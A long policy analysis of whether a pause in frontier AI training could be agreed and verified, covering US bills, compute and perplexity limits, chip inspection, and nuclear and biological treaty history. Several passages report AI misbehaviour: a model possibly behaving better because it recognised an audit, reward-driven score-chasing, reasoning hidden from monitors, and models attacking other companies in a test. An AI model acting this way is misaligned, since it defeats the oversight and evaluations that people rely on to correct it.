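| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Government can block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Only indirectly, by blocking models |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Only indirectly, by delaying releases |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Yes, the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |
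| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Outlaws superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits; creates a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Yes, it would pause advanced development |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the law Amodei has asked for, with evaluators inside companies and a limit on speed. Some of Karpf's criticism of evaluators invited in by a company would not apply to government evaluators, because the company could not expel them. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would apply from about July 2028. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the best score on Epoch AI's index would rise by another 21 points in those 18 months, a little more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

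The Sanders-Casar bill would act more directly, but like any ban on superintelligence, it has to define what it bans before the dangerous system exists, and that definition may already cover today's products. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) makes this objection in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Supporters of a pause may see that as a reason to back the bill, since they want companies to stop well short of superintelligence. Casar has since called for a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, and named it a priority for the next Congress.

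Republicans lost control of Congress in the November elections, so sponsors of these bills may find it easier to get hearings and votes in 2027. But Trump could veto any bill. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer.

If the United States limited training and China did not, Chinese companies could catch up. Congress could reduce that risk by making the strictest limits take effect only when China adopted equivalent ones. A conditional promise would also be more credible in a statute than in a company policy. Anthropic removed its promise to pause by publishing a new version of its policy, whereas a president who wanted to drop a statutory limit would have to persuade Congress.

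### Paris and the United Nations

Other governments have promised more than the United States and China. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

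The promises cover incidents and testing, but each signatory can decide when to test because the testing promise applies only "where appropriate". The United States and China did not sign, so the governments that did have no authority over most of the companies that build frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, so they may end up sending warnings to France that they have made no comparable promise to send to China.

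The two leading powers, the United States and China, used to sign international declarations on AI. Both joined the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, and China also signed the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025, which the United States and the UK refused to sign. As the models have become more capable, the declarations have become slightly more specific, but the countries that matter most no longer sign them, and governments can agree on detailed promises more easily when those that would have to give something up are absent.

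On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He cannot make any state accept one. The United States is the most likely to object. In September 2025 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Chinese officials are friendlier to the UN in public. Vice-President Han Zheng told the UN in September 2026 that countries should develop AI "for the positive and for good", but this wording does not commit China to any specific action.

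A UN framework could be useful even if it set no limits at first. It could give smaller countries a say in what counts as a serious incident, and define terms that the United States and China could later use in their own agreement. On its own, it would not stop a training run in either country.

### Would rivals sabotage a dash for dominance?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states might hold back without an agreement, for fear of what their rivals would do. If only one state had superintelligence, it might dominate all the others, and if it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Rivals who saw a state racing to build superintelligence would therefore have good reason to interfere. They could start with spying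 and covert sabotage of training runs, then turn to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that expects sabotage has less to gain from racing ahead, so it may decide not to try. If they are right, the arms-race objection overlooks an important option, because a country that pauses can still threaten to stop its rival.

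The earlier worked example gives an idea of how reliable the sabotage would have to be. When a catastrophe cost each side 100, a lone racer expected 84, compared with 47 if both paused. Suppose sabotage succeeds with probability q. Success puts the racer back at 47, minus a cost C for its wrecked equipment and lost work. The racer then does better to pause only if

C > 37(1 − q)/q.

If sabotage works 80% of the time, a loss to the racer of just over 9 is enough to deter it. If sabotage works half the time, the loss must exceed 37, and at 20% it must exceed 148, which is more than the prize. Sabotage that only returned the racer to its starting point would not deter the racer unless it were certain to work, because the racer would lose nothing by trying.

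Critics such as Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that sabotage would be as reliable a deterrent as nuclear weapons. A nuclear power can be almost sure of devastating an attacker in return, but a cyberattack on a data centre may fail or only delay the work. It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI companies improve their models in small, similar steps, so a government might wait too long, or attack in panic when its rival was doing nothing unusual. Bombing a data centre would be an act of war, and the rival might retaliate against other kinds of target.

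Recent events fit the theory poorly, though they do not refute it. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry especially about a state using AI to automate AI research, since that could produce a sudden, decisive lead. METR's autumn assessment suggests that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research, and the company has publicly said it expects further acceleration. Yet there has been no public sign of a foreign government sabotaging Anthropic's training runs. Chinese officials may not consider this a dash for dominance, or they may doubt that they could stop it. Outsiders might also mistake covert sabotage for an ordinary technical failure.

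The threat of sabotage is easier to use alongside an agreement than in place of one. If both governments said in advance which steps they would treat as a dash, each could avoid provoking the other by accident, and they could use the new incident channel to explain a suspicious event. Each would still need to see what the other was building. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is harder than the theory assumes. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they cannot show which model is training inside it or whether its developers have found a better algorithm.

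## How a pause could be checked

Inspectors inside a data centre could learn much more than satellite images show, provided the parties had agreed what to look for. An agreement to pause therefore has to set a measurable limit, let each party check whether the others are staying below it, and leave any party that cheats worse off. Most proposals would limit training compute, but that limit becomes less effective as training methods improve. In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about what else to measure.

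### Why a fixed compute limit weakens

Training compute is well suited to inspection because a developer can calculate the total before a run starts and because the chips are physical objects. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single basic calculation. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for a frontier model, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

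Suppose better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor g each year. After t years, a developer training at a fixed cap C can match a model that would have needed

C × gᵗ

when the cap took effect. If g is 3, the cap permits the equivalent of nine times as much compute after two years.

Recent estimates of g are mostly higher than 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on a 2024 study that put it between 2 and 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many tests on one scale, has a central estimate of 6, or about 9 (with a range of 3 to 40) for the models with the most efficient methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for 10 or more. At the low end, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a figure of 3.2, but this is based on the falling price of running open-weight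 models, not the cost of training them. The highest figure, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute.

| g | Equivalent of the cap after two years | Years until the cap permits 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 times | 4.2 |
| 6 | 36 times | 2.6 |
| 10 | 100 times | 2.0 |
| 60 | 3,600 times | 1.1 |

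It is reasonable to plan for training efficiency to improve sixfold each year. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP agreed in December 2026 would by December 2028 allow models that would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP when the cap was agreed. To keep the cap equally strict, negotiators would have to lower it to less than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by then.

They could not safely write that schedule into a treaty, because progress is less smooth than the formula implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change of network design, the switch to the transformer. It also finds that the gains are much larger at large scale than at small scale. A cap might therefore lower g, since developers could no longer move to the scales where new methods help most. AI assistance with research tends to raise g. If methods began to improve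 twice as fast, g would be squared, from 6 to 36.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, gave direct evidence of the problem on 4 December, when he disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has wanted a legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers since June, and that McCandlish expects this to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals'. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, the legal scholar Caputo (2025) had already warned that lawmakers were relying on scale just as companies were turning to other methods.

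On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking compute. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, for instance, assumes that researchers can safely publish better algorithms because inspectors will be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another user replied that McCandlish's wording doesn't rule out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. That is a fair correction, but it gives negotiators only a little more time if g is anywhere near 6.

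According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A limit on all the compute a company uses for research and training would restrain it more than a limit on any single run, but it would be harder to check, because inspectors would have to separate research from serving customers across the company's whole workload.

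### The case for perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure on 22 November. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ]

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the test text, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pre-training loss.

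OpenAI measures its models on its own internal source code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November.

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If that is right, perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts, can stand for a broad range of abilities, including ones that nobody has thought to test. Unlike ordinary benchmarks, it stays informative after models get every question right, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

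Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The loss fell by 0.029 from Astra to the November model, and another drop of that size would bring OpenAI to 0.703. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not train past it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This pause would have a stated exit condition, but it would be partial because companies could still improve models by other means.

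Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute as the basis for a limit. A new method that improves pre-training lowers the loss, which brings the developer closer to a perplexity limit but doesn't count toward a compute cap. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

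### Kaplan's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praises loss as a research tool but argues that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that it does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds after pre-training. The table lists OpenAI's published losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 机器之心 reports them.

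| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Inspectors who watched only loss would therefore have missed most of the progress in those years.

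In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He fitted a line to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's capability score from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0, while the best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year. A cap would therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to closed models, which Ivanov calls "far from given". The true slowdown might well be smaller, since companies that could no longer improve pre-training would presumably put more effort into everything else, but half speed is roughly what some advocates of pacing want.

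Kaplan's second objection is that a company can easily make its loss look worse than it is. Customers use the finished product, so a developer gives up almost nothing by choosing methods that raise pre-training loss without weakening that product. This need not be deliberate fraud, because companies routinely change their training methods for honest reasons. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept the point and conclude that the limit would need technically skilled auditors who can read the training code and data. They think these auditors would notice flagrant cheating, but that what counts as cheating may sometimes be unclear.

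The remaining objection is that capping pre-training would make models less safe. Companies would apply much heavier reinforcement learning to smaller base models, and Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning is more dangerous than pre-training. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to chase scores in unintended ways. To support his argument, Kaplan released results from an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together. Misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 in the smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 in the largest, Fable 5.2, on a scale where lower is better.

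The evidence is thin because it comes from four models at one company, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for the audit. There is also a risk on the other side. As pre-training improves, models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan concedes this but expects monitoring models to improve at the same pace. Nobody has yet shown which of the two dangers grows faster, so this objection is weaker than the argument from o3 and GPT-4.5.

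Comparing companies is an easier problem to solve. Fable 5.2's loss is 0.237 and Astra's is 0.761, but these figures don't show which model is better, because the two companies use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Ivanov corrected for this and found that the choice of test text barely affected his result. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily create a shared test.

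They still support a perplexity limit as a baseline that companies could strengthen later. Their main worry is a compute overhang of better algorithms that developers discover but may not yet use. METR's analysis of OpenAI's figures gives another reason for caution about exact limits. Since early 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen roughly four to ten times faster than before, with no comparable acceleration in capability scores, so negotiators can't rely on a stable relationship between loss and capability.

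### Scores, and the work AI does on AI

A capability score counts the effects of reinforcement learning. Kaplan argues that it is also harder to fake, because a company that wants its model to look weak must either sell a worse product or lie. That argument is weaker for models that a company keeps for its own research, since they have no customers to disappoint. These internal models are now the strongest. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. A developer also learns the score only once the model exists, so inspectors could detect a breach of the limit but could not prevent it.

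Anthropic would combine loss as an early warning, capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Companies would also wait some days before letting a new internal model work on AI research, so that people had time to test it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, thinks the first two deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

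This is sensible for companies that want to slow down and expect their rivals to be mostly honest. For two hostile governments, each extra measure closes a loophole but gives them something else to argue about. Whether AI "led" a piece of research is partly a matter of opinion, unlike the number of chips in a building. Negotiators who distrust each other may have to settle for a cruder limit that they can check.

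### What outsiders could observe

Yonadav Shavit set out the first detailed scheme for checking compute limits in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Under his scheme, each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is working on. The chip's owner keeps a record of every large training run, detailed enough for an inspector to confirm that the run produced the fingerprinted model. Governments track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody can secretly build up a large stock. Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips and ask the owner to account for what they find.

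Sampling makes inspection practical. If a forbidden run used 5% of a company's chips, an inspector who examined 60 of the company's chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used in the run. The inspector could also come after the run had ended, which matters because a run can be short. An H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in large-scale training. At that rate, the 615,000 chips that Epoch AI attributes to the smallest of the five leading American developers could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in under five days.

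Later proposals add methods that do not depend on the chips themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. If each layer had only a 40% chance of catching a violation, and the layers were independent, the six together would catch it 95% of the time. The layers might not be independent in a secretive state, where the same security service could mislead inspectors and intimidate staff. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

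| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | How many chips each buyer receives | Smuggling, resale, and what buyers do with the chips | Partly: companies keep records and some exports need licences, but no international register exists |
| Satellite images and power data | Large sites, new construction, total electricity use | Small sites, and whether chips are training models or serving customers | Yes |
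| Records stored by chips | Which models a chip worked on, and when | Chips outside the scheme, and owners who defeat the security | Only some of the components |
| Separate monitoring devices | Workloads and data moving between machines | Unregistered sites | Not at the scale needed |
| Visiting inspectors | Undeclared equipment and gaps in records | Anything at sites they do not know about | Not for AI |
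| Embedded evaluators | Training plans, unreleased models, AI's share of research | Anything the company withholds | Yes, at Anthropic |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects, including their purpose | Small or loyal teams, and countries where speaking out is dangerous | Yes, with legal protection in some places |

Satellites can check a halt in construction but are much less useful for checking a limit on training. On the same assumption about speed, a 10²⁶ FLOP run lasting three months needs about 32,000 H100s and perhaps 45 megawatts, enough power for about 45,000 US homes. A site of that size is easy to see, but the run would use only about 5% of the smallest leading developer's computing power. It could therefore share a data centre with ordinary customer traffic, and total electricity use might hardly change.

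Embedded evaluators can tell a pause from an ordinary gap between training runs, and Anthropic has just given them a useful test. According to 机器之心, Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Outsiders could not distinguish this from an ordinary gap, but evaluators with access to Anthropic's schedules and computing records could confirm the delay. They could also tell rivals whether the company had moved the chips to reinforcement learning instead. Anthropic says it plans to admit evaluators from several organisations, which would make their findings more credible than those of one small group. The Chinese government would still have little reason to trust American evaluators invited by an American company.

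A Chinese inspector at Anthropic, or an American one at Moonshot, would raise the opposite worry, that the inspector was there to steal. Fingerprints and sealed monitoring devices are partly meant to solve this. With them, an inspector could confirm that a run stayed under the limit without seeing the model, the data or the algorithm. Each side would still have to be sure that the device reported accurately and leaked nothing, even though its rival might have helped to design it.

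In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that states distrust each other and will try hard to cheat, but still conclude that many kinds of agreement could be verified without speculative new technology. More sceptical authors disagree partly because they have different agreements in mind. Confirming that a declared data centre is running only approved models is an engineering problem, but confirming that a large country has no undeclared data centres also depends on intelligence work, whose success engineers cannot guarantee.

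### A low limit or a high one

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt, has written the most complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold, and set a lower limit for further training of existing models. Parties would have to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips.

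These seemingly extreme numbers make sense under the formula. If g is 6, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow models equivalent to today's 10²⁶ FLOP models after 2.6 years. The draft therefore also prohibits research that would make training more efficient. Without that prohibition, even this cap would become ineffective within a few years, and a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would hardly restrain Anthropic now.

A low limit is much harder to police, though. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP lasting three months needs only about 320 chips and half a megawatt. Satellites could not distinguish a site that small from a warehouse or an office block. Negotiators must therefore choose between a high limit, which inspectors could check but which would soon be useless, and a low one, which would last longer but leave far more places to hide a banned run. Better monitoring would make this choice easier but not remove it, because g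 keeps reducing the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model.

The draft is weakest on restricting research. Research is harder to inspect than chips because a researcher can have an idea anywhere and test some ideas on a few machines. The draft relies on legal prohibitions and several kinds of verification, which might deter the large organised teams that do most of this work but are less likely to deter small teams and secret state laboratories. It would also have governments ban a wide area of computer science, including parts that are useful for making AI safer or cheaper.

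### Smuggled chips and models already released

Any count of chips starts from sales records, and smuggling has already made those unreliable. Nvidia would be a main source of data for any chip register. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers that contain the company's chips, according to PBS News in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and Newsweek reports that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

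Nobody knows how many chips are missing, but Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. In one data centre, 140,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in three weeks. Smuggled chips probably end up with many buyers, which makes such a run much harder to organise. However, a cheat would need only about 320 of them to break the draft treaty's limit.

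Smuggling shows how hard it is to keep chips out of a country that wants them. A joint pause would change the incentives, because the Chinese government would have promised to help find hidden chips instead of welcoming them. Governments could also require new chips to report their approximate location. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed optional software for this. Neither measure would locate every chip already sold, so uncertainty would be greatest in the first years of an agreement. Unregistered chips would become less of a threat as they wore out or fell behind newer ones, unless better methods made old chips useful again.

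Inspectors would also miss some work on open-weight models. Developers have already released the parameters of models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and no agreement can recall the copies. A pause could stop further releases and large-scale training of successors, but people could go on improving the models they had. Ivanov's result gives a rough idea of how much, because a released base model has a fixed perplexity, and models with similar perplexity have gained about 7 index points a year from better methods after pre-training. Heavy post-training takes many chips, so inspectors might catch the largest efforts, but they would not catch someone removing a model's safeguards on a rented machine.

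The less likely inspectors are to catch a cheat, the larger the penalty must be. In the earlier example with a catastrophe cost of 100, a fine of more than 43 was enough to make both developers pause if it was certain to be imposed. If inspectors catch a cheat only half the time, the fine must exceed 86. If they catch one in five, it must exceed 215, more than twice the value of the prize. Nobody can fine the United States or China, so the realistic penalties between them are losing access to chips and seeing the other side resume training. The threat to resume training needs no court to enforce it, but it deters only a government that prefers a joint pause to a race.

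### Which pauses could be checked

Inspectors could check some kinds of pause with tools that exist now. A halt to building very large data centres is the easiest to check, because satellites would show the construction. Inspectors could also confirm a complete shutdown of known sites from the fall in power use, though few governments would switch off the products that run there. Within one country, the authorities could verify a temporary stop to the largest training runs at a handful of named companies, because they can demand records, question staff and compare the companies' accounts with those of their cloud providers. Embedded evaluators could start checking a perplexity limit among American companies almost as soon as the companies agreed on a shared test.

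A cap on training compute between the United States and China needs years of preparation. The two governments would have to build a chip register, install monitoring devices that both trusted, and agree on rules for inspecting undeclared sites. If they waited for a crisis before starting, neither could check whether the other was keeping to the limit they negotiated. Separate monitoring devices could be ready sooner than new security features inside chips, because owners could attach them to existing machines. Plan A allows six years between the agreement and the pause. A determined effort might take less time, but the cap would have to fall as methods improved, and each reduction would cover smaller sites.

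For other kinds of pause, nobody knows how to verify that a country has stopped looking for better algorithms, that a secret laboratory is not improving an open-weight model, or that a company's internal models are no more capable than it claims. Representative Casar's proposed ban on recursive self-improvement would be similarly difficult to check. Inspectors would need to distinguish an AI system that helps engineers write code from one that is designing its successor, and the same model running on the same chips might do both.

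## What earlier moratoria and treaties show

Nobody has yet policed a pause in AI training, but governments and scientists have stopped other dangerous work, sometimes with rivals monitoring them and sometimes on trust. These cases contradict the assumption, common among people who think a pause is hopeless, that nobody ever holds back a powerful technology. In 2023 Michael Osborne cited the regulation of nuclear weapons to MPs as a precedent, but the historical record only partly supports his comparison.

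### Three nuclear powers stop testing

Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom carried out 231 atmospheric nuclear tests, according to the National Security Archive (2003). Public alarm grew after an American test in 1954 showered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout.

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced it would stop testing nuclear weapons if nobody else tested them. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. These were conditional pauses, and because their conditions matched, they led to a coordinated pause. All three countries hurried through some last tests in September and October, and talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October.

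Scientists from both sides had spent that summer working out how to detect secret tests. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the air as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions as small as five kilotons. But the governments could not agree on who would staff the posts or when inspectors could visit a suspicious site, so the moratorium ran without inspections.

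The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, and none of them conducted a full-scale test for nearly three years, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* (Kimball and Boese, 2003). France, which had not agreed to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, and it carried out more than 40 tests in two months. In a secret estimate that month, now published as the Office of the Historian's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet military wanted the tests, most urgently to develop missile defences, and the government wanted to look tough in the Berlin crisis. They also thought Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume first that spring. Workers had been preparing the test sites for months,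 and although observers could have detected a large explosion in the air, they could not have detected the decision to prepare for one.

President Kennedy promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium" in a broadcast on 2 March 1962, which the White House published as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*. His officials had considered halting tests again while staying ready to resume them, and had found it impossible. He said that in a free society, top scientists would not keep preparing an experiment that might never happen, and large laboratories could not stay on standby.

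Kennedy's point is a more specific version of the arms-race objection. It implies that an open society loses more in a pause than a secretive one that can order its scientists to keep preparing. This applies to AI companies too, since their researchers can easily change employers. But a paused AI developer could keep its staff busy more easily than a weapons laboratory could, by having them work on existing products and safety research.

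The moratorium was also followed by the kind of jump that critics of an AI pause fear. The nuclear powers held a record 178 tests in 1962, including underground tests. From 1953 to 1958, the three original powers had averaged fewer than 40 atmospheric tests a year. Some of the increase probably came from tests that the moratorium had delayed.

### A ban on the tests that others could see

Negotiators spent years arguing about inspections. American officials first asked for 20 a year and were eventually willing to consider five or six. The Soviet Union offered two or three at most, then withdrew that offer in July 1963. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said inspectors would be spies. In his memoirs, quoted by the National Security Archive, he admitted that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A government that is behind in AI might refuse inspectors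 for the same reason.

The negotiators solved the problem by banning only tests in the air, under water and in space, which other countries could detect without entering Soviet territory. They finished the text in ten days, and the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It is still in force, and Kimball and Boese count 124 parties. France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty still greatly reduced fallout, so a treaty can achieve its main aim even if some countries don't join.

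The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did little to slow the arms race. The superpowers tested underground for three more decades, and Kennedy won the support of his military chiefs by promising them an aggressive underground programme and more money for the weapons laboratories. Public pressure for a complete ban faded once the visible explosions stopped. Some underground tests leaked radioactive gas across borders, and documents released by the National Security Archive (2013) show that both governments tacitly agreed not to publicise the leaks.

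A cap on the largest AI training runs could likewise be easier to agree on than a complete halt, but it could push companies towards post-training and better algorithms.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Osborne was talking about the use of nuclear weapons, and no country has used one in war since 1945. But a country that fires a nuclear weapon can expect retaliation and can't hide what it did, whereas a country that trains a better AI model gets a useful product and can do much of the work unobserved.

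A pause would restrain development, and the record of restraining the development of nuclear weapons is mixed. Four countries had tested a nuclear weapon by 1961 and nine have them today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that Kennedy feared there might be in the 1970s. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas estimates in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that governments started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

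However, most of the countries that gave up were followers. The leaders accepted limits late, and those limits did not last. The New START treaty limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the limits ran only until February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile*. If AI follows the same pattern, persuading other countries to stay out of the race will be easier than persuading the United States and China to stop.

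A stored warhead does no damage unless there is an accident or somebody fires it, but OpenAI's models attacked other companies during a test in July 2026, before anyone had decided to release them. A rule on the use of finished models would apply too late to prevent such an attack.

Nuclear history does offer one warning against racing, because governments sometimes believe a rival will carry on when it has already stopped. Matt Clifford, who told MPs about the pressure on testing time, points out in his newsletter that Nazi Germany abandoned its bomb programme as early as 1942. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb before Germany did, was therefore a race against a rival that had dropped out.

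### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke in secret

The United States unilaterally gave up its biological weapons programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stockpiles over the next few years. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from Britain's draft treaty. Governments signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons.

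Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities. Some of the factories could together have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to.

Fear of an American programme was probably not the main reason. American agencies had used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union, falsely, that the United States was continuing in secret, but Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former officials that this did not affect the decision. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes the decision partly to Soviet biologists, whose field was behind the West's and who could bring genetic engineering into the country by presenting it as a military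 need. People inside a country may have their own reasons to continue a programme even after the country's rival has stopped.

Western governments learned the scale of the programme from a person rather than an instrument, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close the programme, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. In 1992 Russia's deputy foreign minister admitted that banned work had continued until that March (*The Independent's Russia broke germ weapons ban*). The Soviet Union, and then Russia, had broken the treaty for 17 years.

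The Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is the best historical evidence for the claim that governments could not check a pause. But the convention failed to catch the Soviet Union partly because negotiators had removed the inspections, so the case shows what can happen when nobody tries to verify a ban. A biological laboratory is also harder to identify than a large data centre, because much of its equipment could be for making vaccines. In that respect it is more like a small team working on better training algorithms.

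Stopping first did the United States little harm. Leitenberg found that Soviet delivery systems could not have reached the continental United States apart from Alaska, and the country still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that paused frontier AI while a rival cheated might have no comparable substitute.

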